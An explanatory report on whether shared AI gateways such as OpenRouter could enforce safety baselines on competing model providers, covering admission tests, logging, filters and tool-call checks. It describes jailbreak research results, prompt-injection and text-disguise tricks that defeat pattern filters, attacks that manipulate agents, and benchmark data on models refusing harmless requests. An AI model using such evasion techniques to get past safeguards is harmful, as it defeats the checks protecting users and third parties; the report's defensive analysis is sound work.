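# Can a shared model-routing layer enforce safety baselines across competing AI providers?

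## What is a model-routing layer, and what would a safety baseline on it contain?

A model-routing layer, or gateway, is a service that stands between applications and the companies that run AI models. It passes each request to a company that can answer it, so a software team can use several companies' models through one account, one technical format and one bill instead of separate ones for each company.

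The companies that answer the routed requests are providers. Some are developers, which offer models they trained themselves, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others are hosts, which run models that someone else trained. Hosting is common with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") so that anyone with enough hardware can run the models. An endpoint is one provider's offer of one model.

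Endpoints for the same model can differ a good deal. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) describes running a chat assistant on open-weight models, where a request for one DeepSeek model could go to any of about twenty companies. On a test of how well the model uses external software, DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 81 percent, while DigitalOcean's endpoint scored 58 percent with the same weights.

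A gateway routes requests to many competing providers, so it seems like a natural place for rules that no provider would want to adopt alone. A safety baseline would be a set of minimum rules on harmful use, logging and incidents that every provider behind the gateway must meet. Whether the gateway could enforce these rules depends first on what it does with a request.

### The path of a request

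Suppose a customer asks a travel company's chatbot a question. The chatbot sends the gateway a message containing the prompt, the name of the model, some settings and an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the company's account.

The gateway looks up the key and checks that the account is valid and can pay. A key can be easy to get. On OpenRouter, the largest public gateway, a new user signs up with a Google or GitHub account or a MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, buys prepaid credits and creates a key.

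Next the gateway applies policies. Some apply to the text itself. Chrystal China's IBM explainer, *What is an AI gateway?*, lists removing personal data and filtering content among a gateway's usual functions. Other policies limit which endpoints may receive the request. According to OpenRouter's technical guide, *Provider Routing*, customers can name providers to use or avoid, set a maximum price, or accept only endpoints with zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider promises not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. By default, OpenRouter also uses providers that store data and may train on it.

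From the endpoints that remain, the gateway picks one. OpenRouter compares them on six measures, which it takes from recent traffic:

- the price a customer would really pay, after discounts for repeated text;
- the speed of the output;
- the wait before the answer begins;
- how often the provider turns requests away for lack of capacity;
- how often requests fail through the provider's fault;
- whether the model's instructions to outside software arrive in a usable format.

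OpenRouter then chooses by a weighted lottery, which sends most requests to the providers with the best results. Weaker providers keep a small share so that the system can detect any improvement. A provider with far more errors than its rivals gets no requests until it recovers.

None of the six measures concerns safety. But the routing layer already measures providers continuously and moves traffic away from unreliable ones, much as a safety baseline would have to do with unsafe ones.

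The gateway then translates the request into the format the provider expects and forwards it. Hugging Face runs the main public library of open-weight models and also operates a gateway. Its manual for the gateway, *Inference Providers*, lists this translation as one of the service's main attractions, along with a single access token for login and billing. If the provider fails to respond, the gateway tries another. If it responds, the gateway streams the answer back to the application as the model produces it. Finally, the gateway counts the text tokens (the fragments, each about three quarters of an English word, in which the industry measures use) and charges the account.

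So the prompt and the answer both pass through the gateway's hands. What happens in between, on the provider's machines, does not.

### Four kinds of gateway

Whose rules a gateway could apply depends on who controls it. A shared baseline best fits a public marketplace such as OpenRouter, which is open to anyone who signs up. Its operator is a separate company from most of the providers it lists, decides which of them to list, and has contracts with both providers and users.

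Cloud model catalogues such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's cloud platform sell access to models from many developers alongside storage and computing power. The cloud company often runs these models in its own data centres, making it both gateway and host. It can then see directly how the data is handled, which a marketplace cannot do when another company hosts the model. A safety baseline on such a catalogue would largely bind the cloud company that wrote it.

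Many companies also run their own gateways. They can install LiteLLM, an open-source program, on their own servers, or buy a gateway as part of a larger product. Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway* describes functions typical of the second option. An employer can decide which teams may use which models, cap their spending, send traffic to a backup when a model fails, check the content of each request and response, and log both for audit. Nearly all of these functions govern the employer's own staff and software. The employer is just a customer of the providers and can take its business elsewhere.

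Relays resell access to models without disclosing where they send requests. Customers cannot tell which company produced an answer or be sure that it came from the advertised model. A rule for providers cannot be applied when nobody outside the relay can identify the provider.

### Gateways behind gateways

A request can also pass through several gateways in a row. Hugging Face used its own router until November 16, 2026, when *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026) announced that requests to language models would go through OpenRouter's instead. An application still presents its Hugging Face token, but OpenRouter now chooses the provider from a pool of more than 80. Hugging Face's manual from before the switch listed 18 providers, including Hugging Face itself.

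Routing layers can also be chained on the provider side. Google's cloud platform and Amazon Bedrock both appear on OpenRouter as providers, so a request can go from a company's internal gateway to OpenRouter, then to a cloud catalogue, and finally to a model. Chrystal China notes that within a single company, a central gateway may sit above smaller ones for particular teams.

Chaining gateways complicates a baseline because each gateway deals mainly with its immediate neighbours in the chain. A gateway in the middle can identify the account that sent a request, but that account may belong to another gateway with thousands of customers of its own. Unless the first gateway passes along some identifier, the second cannot distinguish one abusive user from the ordinary ones, so it has to cut off all of them or none. The baseline also has to specify which gateway tests the provider, which keeps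 the records and which is notified of an incident.

### OpenRouter's size and sale

OpenRouter is the obvious test case because of its size. When it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe on August 19, 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day, across over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. It also reported that it had grown at least tenfold every year since it was founded in 2023.

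Investors had valued OpenRouter at a reported $1.3 billion only months earlier. The companies did not publish the sale price. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) attributes its figure to people familiar with the matter, while Dina's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (2026) cites the New York Times for $7.5 billion and Axios for more than $8 billion. Stripe (2026) announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* points out that Stripe already handled payments for companies that sell AI, so it now serves both sellers and buyers.

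OpenRouter promised in its announcement that it would continue to base its routing only on what is best for the user. A safety baseline would be hard to reconcile with that promise, because it would sometimes remove the cheapest or fastest endpoint from the list for the sake of people who are neither OpenRouter's customers nor its suppliers.

### What the baseline would contain

The baseline has three parts, and each could bind providers, customers or both. Concrete rules might look like this:

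| Part | Sample rule for a provider | Matching rule for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Each endpoint refuses at least 95 percent of a secret set of requests for help with serious crimes, and answers at least 95 percent of harmless requests on similar subjects. The gateway repeats the test every three months. | The application may not seek help with those crimes, or knowingly pass on such requests from its users. |
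| Logging | The provider keeps each prompt and answer for 30 days, opens them only to investigate suspected abuse, and then deletes them. | The application attaches a code for the individual user to each request, and keeps the key to those codes for 30 days. |
| Incidents | A provider that learns that its endpoint helped someone attempt serious harm tells the gateway within 24 hours. The gateway warns the other providers of that model within another 24. | An application that discovers such use tells the gateway within 24 hours and suspends the user. |

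The safety rule applies to endpoints because testing a model once, at its developer's own endpoint, would not be enough. A host can change an open-weight model's settings, leave out the developer's filters, or serve a version with the trained refusals removed. The rule needs its second half because an endpoint that refused every request would pass the first. Even a well-designed test covers only the kinds of request it includes, and an endpoint that meets a 95 percent pass mark may still answer a harmful request if a user keeps trying.

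A logging rule must specify what the record contains, who holds it and for how long. Under the sample rule the provider holds the record, but the gateway could hold it instead, since it handles the same text. Either choice conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR), which some customers buy so that no record exists. OpenRouter already has a middle category, "Safety Retention" endpoints, which may keep prompts and answers only to prevent abuse and do not train on them. A customer who asks for ZDR can still reach these endpoints unless their settings specify ZDR only. A baseline could make this middle category the minimum, but it would then have to abolish strict ZDR or make an exception for it.

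The main difficulty with incidents is deciding what counts as one. The gateway will receive too many reports to handle if every successful trick question counts, but requiring proof of actual harm will delay warnings until they are no longer useful to other providers. The sample rule sets the threshold at attempted serious harm and calls for notice before there has been time to establish the cause.

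The split between providers and customers matters because the gateway has different powers over each. It can suspend a customer's key, and it can cut a provider's share of traffic or remove its endpoint. Gateways already set admission requirements for providers. OpenRouter has about 80 providers and about 10 million customers. Testing every endpoint of 80 companies is manageable, and a company that has been removed cannot easily return under another name, whereas a suspended customer often can by using a new email address or wallet. Customer rules are also more familiar, since any online service has terms of use, while binding competing providers to a common standard is harder and less tested.

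### A yardstick for gatekeepers

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but might have prevented. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are a standard example. A gatekeeper can stop the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For instance, a fraudulent company cannot sell its shares if no accountant will sign its accounts. A gateway is in a similar position because it can refuse to carry a provider's traffic or a customer's requests.

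According to Kraakman, making gatekeepers enforce rules works under four conditions. He had legal duties in mind, but the conditions are just as useful for judging rules that a gateway adopts by contract.

**Direct penalties are not enough.** The gateway is needed only if regulators cannot practicably deter serious misconduct by punishing the wrongdoers themselves. This often seems to be the case, because careless hosts can be hard to fine when they are in other countries, and abusive users can be hard to find behind cryptocurrency wallets.

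**The gatekeeper would not do enough without a duty.** A duty to keep wrongdoers out adds little but paperwork if a business already has good reason to do so. Gateways have some reason, since a scandal could drive away customers and suppliers. But OpenRouter's default routing favors price, speed and reliability, so a provider gains no traffic from it by being safer.

**The gatekeeper must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably,** whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. An accountant's refusal does little good if another accountant will sign. Similarly, a customer refused by one gateway may be able to use a rival gateway, go directly to the provider, or run an open-weight model at home. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that routing could become a commodity. If it does, customers will find it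 easy to leave a strict gateway for a lax one, and gateway operators, who earn money from traffic, will know that being strict could lose them business.

**Rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.** That cost varies greatly between the baseline's requirements. Sending a few hundred test requests to each endpoint every three months is cheap, but checking 10 trillion tokens a day for signs of abuse costs far more. Confirming that a provider deleted its records after 30 days may require access to machines that the gateway does not control.

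## What do gateways now require of the providers behind them?

Gateways already reject some providers and demote others, but mostly for technical and commercial reasons. OpenRouter, for example, publishes the steps of its admission process.

### Getting onto OpenRouter

OpenRouter takes each new provider through five steps:

1. The provider fills in an application about its infrastructure, endpoints, models and data policies. This takes about 15 minutes.
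2. OpenRouter scores the provider's technical compatibility, reliability, prices and performance.
3. The two companies sign a non-disclosure agreement and meet on a call.
4. The provider answers a security questionnaire, uploads its security documents and accepts OpenRouter's provider terms.
5. OpenRouter sends test traffic to check the endpoint's speed and how it handles errors. Customers' requests then begin to arrive.

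OpenRouter requires each provider to have an interface in OpenAI's format, a machine-readable list of its models and prices, a company email address and a published data policy, and to bill OpenRouter monthly. Zero data retention (ZDR) and a SOC 2 report (an outside auditor's assessment of how a company protects data) help an application, but OpenRouter requires neither. Card schemes, by contrast, impose a security standard on every business that handles card numbers.

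The data policy has to state whether the provider logs prompts, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on them. This rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum standard, so a provider that stores and trains on every prompt complies as fully as one that stores none.

None of the published steps tests what a model refuses to do. The questionnaire or the provider terms could contain a safety rule, but the scoring and test traffic measure service quality.

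An obvious place to add a safety test is when an existing provider lists a new model. OpenRouter's *Provider Integration* explains that the company's software detects the new model, runs baseline tests, and opens the endpoint to customers once it passes and has a price. Adding a refusal test would catch a host that joined with a model that refuses harmful requests and later added a version with the refusals removed.

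OpenRouter also has some bargaining power over newcomers. It has a large backlog of applications and warns that it cannot accept everyone. But it reviews companies with proprietary models first, and turning away the only supplier of a model would be much harder.

### Data-policy tiers

OpenRouter sorts endpoints into three tiers by what the provider may do with a customer's text. The strictest is zero data retention (ZDR). The next, Safety Retention, allows storage only to prevent abuse. In the ordinary tier, the provider keeps data for a stated period and may train on it if its listing says so.

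Under Safety Retention, providers can store requests that do not look suspicious, though some choose to store less. OpenRouter reports that Google has required Safety Retention for its models on Vertex, its cloud catalogue, since October 18, 2026, but stores only prompts that its safety classifiers flag and keeps them for up to 90 days.

By default, a self-serve account with ZDR turned on can still reach Safety Retention endpoints, but an enterprise account cannot. A baseline that made Safety Retention the minimum would therefore mostly upset large companies, the customers gateway operators least want to lose.

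When OpenRouter cannot establish a provider's policy, it assumes that the provider both stores data and trains on it. OpenRouter then sends that provider no requests from customers who exclude providers that do either, which gives it a good reason to disclose its policy. A safety baseline could similarly treat an untested endpoint as one that failed.

OpenRouter has also persuaded some providers to accept stricter data terms than their usual ones. A gateway can therefore change what providers do, although these agreements push them to keep less data, and a logging rule would push them to keep more. OpenRouter itself moved toward keeping more data when it announced that, from October 27, 2026, it would screen all requests for child sexual abuse material, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) traffic, and might keep flagged content for review and reporting.

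### What the ranking rewards

Once admitted, a provider competes for traffic. OpenRouter calculates each endpoint's uptime as the share of requests that succeed, excluding errors caused by users. An endpoint keeps its normal priority at 95 percent or more, drops down the order between 80 and 94 percent, and serves only as a fallback below 80 percent. Price and speed also affect how much traffic a provider gets, and OpenRouter publishes each provider's speed beside its rivals'.

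OpenRouter puts requests that let a model use external software (tool calls) through an extra sorting step called Auto Exacto. It compares providers of the same model on speed, how often tool calls succeed and OpenRouter's own benchmark tests. A provider that falls too far below the median goes to the back of the queue. The benchmark threshold is the tightest, at one standard deviation below the median. OpenRouter estimates this threshold in a way that a single extreme result cannot distort. Providers with too little data rank behind those with good results and ahead of those with bad ones.

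OpenRouter could add a refusal test to its benchmarks. Suppose five hosts of the same model refuse 97, 96, 95, 94 and 70 percent of a secret set of harmful requests. The median is 95 and four of the five scores are within two points of it, so only the last host would lose traffic. That host would have a commercial reason to find out what had gone wrong.

This would reward safety, but it would not create a baseline, which needs a fixed threshold like the one for uptime. The method only compares hosts with each other, so if the five hosts refused 61, 61, 60, 59 and 59 percent, all of them would keep top priority. It also needs at least four providers of the same model, and many proprietary models have one or two.

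Demotion is also a weak defense against deliberate misuse. Customers can name the provider they want, so someone looking for the host with the worst safeguards could still select it. OpenRouter would have to remove the endpoint to prevent this.

OpenRouter's current uptime formula may penalize some safeguards because it counts errors that interrupt an answer against the provider. If a provider's filter cuts off a dangerous answer and reports this as an error, the provider's uptime falls. A safety baseline would need a separate code for such interruptions and a check that providers were not using it to hide ordinary failures.

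### Cloud catalogues

Cloud companies run many of the models in their catalogues, so they can add safeguards themselves. Amazon Bedrock's built-in content filter is narrow. In its transparency report for 2024, Amazon said that Bedrock automatically detects, rejects and reports known child sexual abuse material. Amazon leaves it to customers to configure broader filters, called Guardrails.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also looks for abuse on Bedrock more generally, and may use automated systems to find breaches of its own policies or the model developer's. AWS says each developer on Bedrock has its own acceptable-use policy, so what counts as abuse can differ between models.

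The records differ too. The table combines the rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* with Google's rule for Vertex:

| Models | What the cloud company may keep to detect abuse | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Flagged requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Eligible customers who ask for full ZDR |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Customers eligible for a special safeguards program, until December 31, 2026 |
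| Google's models on Vertex | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Customers whose own contract with Google includes ZDR |

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt from the Bedrock rule that covers its other models, whereas Google's Safety Retention on Vertex also covers some open-weight models. Claude models older than Fable 5 kept their existing terms on Bedrock.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, if a customer has set its account to zero retention and calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error. A marketplace could enforce a logging baseline in the same way, so that no customer's text is logged without the customer's agreement.

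AWS has already changed who holds the records. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to turn on data sharing to use it. The security firm Securosis complained that a single account-wide command then let Anthropic hold prompts and answers for 30 days, and that AWS had given no warning. Under the current rules, AWS stores the records itself and does not share them with outside model developers. Customers should find this easier to accept, but it works because AWS runs the models. OpenRouter would have to store the text itself or rely on each host to do so.

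The developers disagree about whether such records are necessary. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for business users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a system that OpenAI is testing. OpenAI wants to detect patterns of misuse across related requests and receive only a narrow safety signal, without keeping the text. OpenAI accepts in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only over several interactions. If its system works, a baseline requiring 30 days of stored text would force OpenAI to give up a more private way of reaching the same goal. The baseline might work better if it specified what a provider must be able to detect.

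### Rules that developers impose

Developers also use gateways to bind customers. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, last updated in August 2026, a customer must follow the separate terms of every model it uses and is responsible for any breach by its own users. OpenRouter can cut off access to a model if it reasonably suspects a breach or if the provider asks. It can also demand information to confirm compliance. Developers can bar particular countries or organizations, and customers may not use a virtual private network to get around this.

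Big customers get much the same terms. Under OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement*, each provider retains sole control over access to its model. Even on a cloud catalogue, model developers can have access cut off abruptly. InfoQ (2026) reported that on June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, citing a US export-control directive.

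Gateways already enforce usage rules, but the rules are largely the developers' own. OpenRouter bans illegal use for every model. Beyond that, a customer whose plans would break one developer's terms can often use the same account to choose a model with looser terms. A common baseline would remove that option for the most serious harms.

Some gateways also help developers find the individual user behind a request. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs one such gateway. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how an application can attach a code for each user, which Vercel passes to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The code contains no personal information, and Vercel still sends it if the request is switched to a different provider. OpenRouter similarly sends a scrambled identity when a provider requires one. If an application supplies no codes, a block triggered by one user can affect the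 whole account.

This is close to the customer's half of the sample logging rule. Applications have a selfish reason to comply, since the code protects their other users from being cut off. But a dishonest application can invent new codes. Vercel's list of recipients also covers only the models of three large developers, which leaves out hosts of other companies' open-weight models.

Gateways make it harder for providers to check customers' identities. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves before using some of its newest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to involve government photo ID and said one likely motive was to block malicious developers. When a customer uses a gateway, OpenAI normally sees the gateway's account and not the customer's.

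One way around this is for customers to bring their own key, meaning they open an account with the developer and let the gateway use it. OpenRouter still requires this for o3 Pro, an OpenAI model from June 2025. OpenRouter does not say why, so identity checks are only a plausible guess. Whatever the reason, OpenAI can apply its own checks to the customer, while OpenRouter only forwards the requests.

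OpenAI's current rules are more flexible. According to its *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business records, proof of identity or both, depending on the product or model. A person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. Those who fail verification keep their existing access.

OpenAI goes further for its most advanced cybersecurity models. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that since September 1, 2026, approved users have had to log in with a physical security key, so they cannot fully automate their access. This requirement fits badly with a gateway, which is built to forward automated requests. Developers seem to be reserving their strictest checks for customers they deal with directly. A safety baseline at the gateway would add the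 most protection where no developer monitors use, especially at the hosts of open-weight models.

### A candidate admission test

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, proposed a minimum standard that a gateway could adapt for this purpose. The standard concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse.

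The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a set of common jailbreaks. No known or easily found version of those jailbreaks may reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard is deliberately low, and developers can meet it with defenses that others have described publicly and already use.

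The researchers combined 67 techniques into 1,500 jailbreaks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. Each jailbreak first faced a few harmful requests in each of five fields, and only the successful ones moved on to larger sets. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one field. The results for the newest models, from June and July 2026, were far apart:

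| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 built by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs are for an attacker who already has the researchers' tools. The counts are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks in a sample checked by people. They wrongly flagged only about 2 percent of the failed attempts. That second error rate matters more for an admission test, because a rejected provider would surely dispute the result. The graders did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so a more determined attacker may still jailbreak a model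 that passes.

Timm and colleagues tested four developers' own services, but a gateway would have to adapt their test because it most needs to test hosts. Hosts can add filters around an open-weight model, but those that do not may score very badly. The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to draft many of their harmful requests. All 360 requests in the final set are harmful, so the gateway would also need to add harmless ones, as in the sample safety rule.

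The full test is also large. Its first stage alone takes 60,000 attempts per model, and a gateway may have several endpoints for each of its hundreds of models. A shorter version could still catch the weakest endpoints. At the rates in the table, 100 random jailbreaks would miss Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness about one time in six, but ten from the expert's collection would miss it about one time in 500. Trying ten jailbreaks on all 360 requests would take 3,600 attempts, which is manageable.

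Such a short test would work only if the jailbreaks stayed secret. Otherwise, a provider could block those ten and fix nothing else. FAR.AI keeps the details out of its public version and offers them on request to governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. A gateway would need to persuade FAR.AI to share the details or hire someone to build its own set of jailbreaks.

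OpenRouter would also need permission to run the test itself. It forbids customers to attack models without its written approval, partly because many developers' terms prohibit such attacks. The simplest way to get those developers to agree would be to write a right to test into the terms that every provider accepts when joining.

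## What can a gateway inspect and block in the traffic?

An admission test samples a provider's behavior before the provider serves customers. After that, every prompt and answer passes through the gateway, so the gateway can also check individual requests and block some. Gateways use three kinds of control to do this.

Someone might write to a shop's support chatbot that can issue refunds, "Please refund my order to my new card." A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, checks whether the message is harmful and passes it because the wording is polite and ordinary. A tool-call check examines the action the chatbot then proposes, perhaps a $900 refund to a card the shop has no record of. An identity rule determines whether this caller may order refunds at all.

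### Filters that read the text

The text filter that needs the least computing power is a list of patterns. OpenRouter offers customers one against prompt injection, which hides instructions for a model in text it will read, such as a web page. Customers who turn it on choose whether the filter responds to a match by recording it and letting the request through, removing the matching words, or rejecting the request. The filter also checks for common disguises, including misspelled keywords, invisible characters and foreign letters that look Latin, but OpenRouter calls it "a filter, not a security boundary."

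Disguising an attack's text can defeat a pattern list almost completely. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety wrapper built at Intel for a single model. Its patterns flagged 38.7 percent of attacks in plain text. Swapping letters for numbers, using look-alike characters and inserting an invisible space each cut that to 0.4 percent. Converting the text back to plain letters before matching raised the figure to 45.8 percent, with no more false alarms than on plain text.

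A trained classifier has different weaknesses. The Intel team tested a public classifier from ProtectAI on the same material. It caught 36 percent of documents with hidden instructions, compared with 14 percent for the patterns, and raised no false alarms on plain text. But on disguised text, it flagged 29 to 53 percent of the harmless items.

The Intel wrapper does more than match patterns. It adds safety guidance to the prompt, marks outside documents as untrusted and can replace a dangerous answer. In its broadest test, on six models, it significantly reduced unsafe answers on the two weakest:

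| Model | Unsafe answers to attacks, no wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.9% |

This evidence is thin because Khan and colleagues ran each combination only once, and two of their 18 comparisons were significant, when about one would look significant by chance alone. The models were also no safer against attacks that the patterns caught than against attacks that the patterns missed, so any benefit probably came from the added guidance and the untrusted marking.

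The wrapper also had a flaw that a gateway could easily repeat. When its patterns found nothing wrong, it sent the model a message saying so and encouraging it to complete the task. On disguised attacks, Claude Haiku 5.5 then completed 16 percent of harmful tool tasks, compared with none without the wrapper. MAI Code 1.1 Flash went from 12 to 28 percent. Each increase is only four tasks out of 25, but the message could plausibly have caused it. If a gateway labeled requests as screened, a provider might similarly relax its own checks on the harmful requests that the gateway had missed.

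Guidance written for one model may also make another less safe. The success rate of harmful requests on GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 1.3 to 10.7 percent when it was tested with an early version of the wrapper tuned on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the test was too small to rule out chance. A gateway with hundreds of models would be safer blocking requests than rewriting them.

Answers are harder to filter than prompts because they arrive in pieces. The gateway can either hold the pieces until it has enough text to judge, which makes the user wait, or pass them on and risk cutting off a dangerous answer too late.

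### Checks on tool calls

An agent is a model that can act through other software. It writes a tool call, such as "send this email," and a program carries it out. If that program belongs to the customer, the call passes through the gateway first, and the gateway can block it. OpenRouter introduced such a check, called Armor, in October 2026.

Armor uses a decision model called Jev. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with the software company Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and speed. Cyril says that, in general, engineers must weigh the flexibility of using a language model as the judge against reliability and portability.

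A fixed set of rules can also do the job. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, presents a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and the gateway links the session to whoever sent the last verified message. When the agent tries to use a tool, the gateway checks three things:

- whether that person's role allows the tool;
- whether the details, such as the file, web address or recipient, are acceptable;
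- whether recent use has exceeded a limit.

The rules sit on a separate machine that the agent cannot log in to, so an attacker who tricks the agent cannot use it to change the rules.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks, adapted from an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate live agents. Each model faced each attack five times and failed if it made the dangerous call even once. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. Qwen3 Max completed four attacks before its provider's rate limits stopped the test, and refused one of them.

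With the gateway on, no dangerous call reached a tool, whichever model made it. This result was close to guaranteed, as Kodathala acknowledges, because the test gave the caller a role that the rules barred from using the tools each attack needed. The test still shows that such a rule protects a weak model as well as a strong one. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

A content classifier flagged only four of the eight attacks as unsafe. Eight is a tiny sample, but the reason for the misses applies widely. A request to delete a log file, for example, contains no harmful language and is a problem only when someone without permission makes it.

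Strict rules also block legitimate work. Kodathala set a gateway in a simulated bank to allow payments only to known recipients. It stopped all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also stopped a customer's legitimate first payment to someone new. The two models tested completed every ordinary task without the gateway and 80 percent with it.

A public marketplace would find such rules harder to write, because it rarely knows a user's role or which payees a business trusts. Tool-call checks mainly protect honest customers whose agents have been tricked. They do little against a dishonest customer, who can ask the model to write a dangerous command as ordinary text and then run it by hand.

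### Rules tied to the caller

Checking the requester's identity made a large difference in another of Kodathala's comparisons, which replayed nine incidents from the same experiment. The full system blocked all nine, while a version that checked the details of each call but not who made it blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner needs. A gateway that can't identify the requester must either allow or forbid such a tool for everyone.

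Gateways already let employers limit which models their staff can use and how much they can spend. When several such rules apply to one employee or API key, OpenRouter enforces the strictest one. It could add a safety baseline as another rule that applies to every account and that customers could tighten but not loosen.

PayPal applies identity rules through its internal gateway, Cosmos. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cosmos serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens a day. That is roughly a fiftieth of OpenRouter's volume.

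Cosmos splits the work between a control service and a small program inside the gateway. The control service identifies the caller, checks that they are allowed to use the model and have budget left, and fetches the provider's key, so the application never holds the key. The program then translates the request, and later the answer, and counts the tokens. By default, the streamed answer never waits for the control service.

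In a benchmark at about 2,200 requests a second, Cosmos added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and at most 11 milliseconds for 99 percent of requests. Model calls take seconds, so users would not notice. The benchmark used a simulated provider and covered only the core steps before a request leaves the gateway. A filter that reads the text would add to the delay.

If the control service fails, Cosmos rejects requests instead of letting them through unchecked. A marketplace that enforced a safety baseline would also have to choose between the two. Rejecting requests could cut off thousands of businesses whenever the safety filter broke down, but letting them through would give attackers a reason to break the filter.

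PayPal tests new rules in shadow mode, where Cosmos records what a rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. A typical spending rule warns users by email at 90 percent of their allowance and blocks requests at 100 percent. These methods govern budgets and access to models, not harmful use. Cosmos can also filter personal and payment data out of prompts, and Sasidharan and colleagues list further safety controls as work in progress.

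Shadow mode would suit a filter for harmful use, since a month of it would show how many ordinary customers the filter would affect. Warnings, which help employees who have nearly used up their budget, would work less well for this filter because telling an attacker which request raised suspicion helps the attacker avoid it.

### How the route affects refusals

A gateway's filter adds to the provider's own safeguards, which can differ enormously. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each. Each set of three prompts asked for similar work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from the most tightly controlled microbes and toxins. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6.

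Adjusted for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. The models' training may not fully explain this difference, because in a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, every refusal from the four Claude models came back as a content-filter notice rather than text the model had written. Weidener and colleagues therefore read their result as a measure of the access path, meaning the model together with any filters around it. Separating the model's effect from the filters' would require testing the same model over different routes, which they leave to later work.

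If they are right, a gateway can change a customer's safeguards by accident. When one provider fails and the gateway switches to another provider of the same model, the request may lose a filter that the first provider added.

*RefusalBench* also shows why the sample safety rule tests harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 percent of the prompts about harmless proteins. Grok 4.20 refused only 3 percent of those, but 81.7 percent of the prompts in the riskiest group. Even the prompts in that group described legitimate research, so not every refusal was correct. On the 15 plainly harmful prompts, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one attempt in 75. A gateway's own filter would add the most protection for models like these.

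### False alarms at scale

Suppose a gateway handles 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. Its filter performs very well, catching 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes about 3,400 hours. For even half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000.

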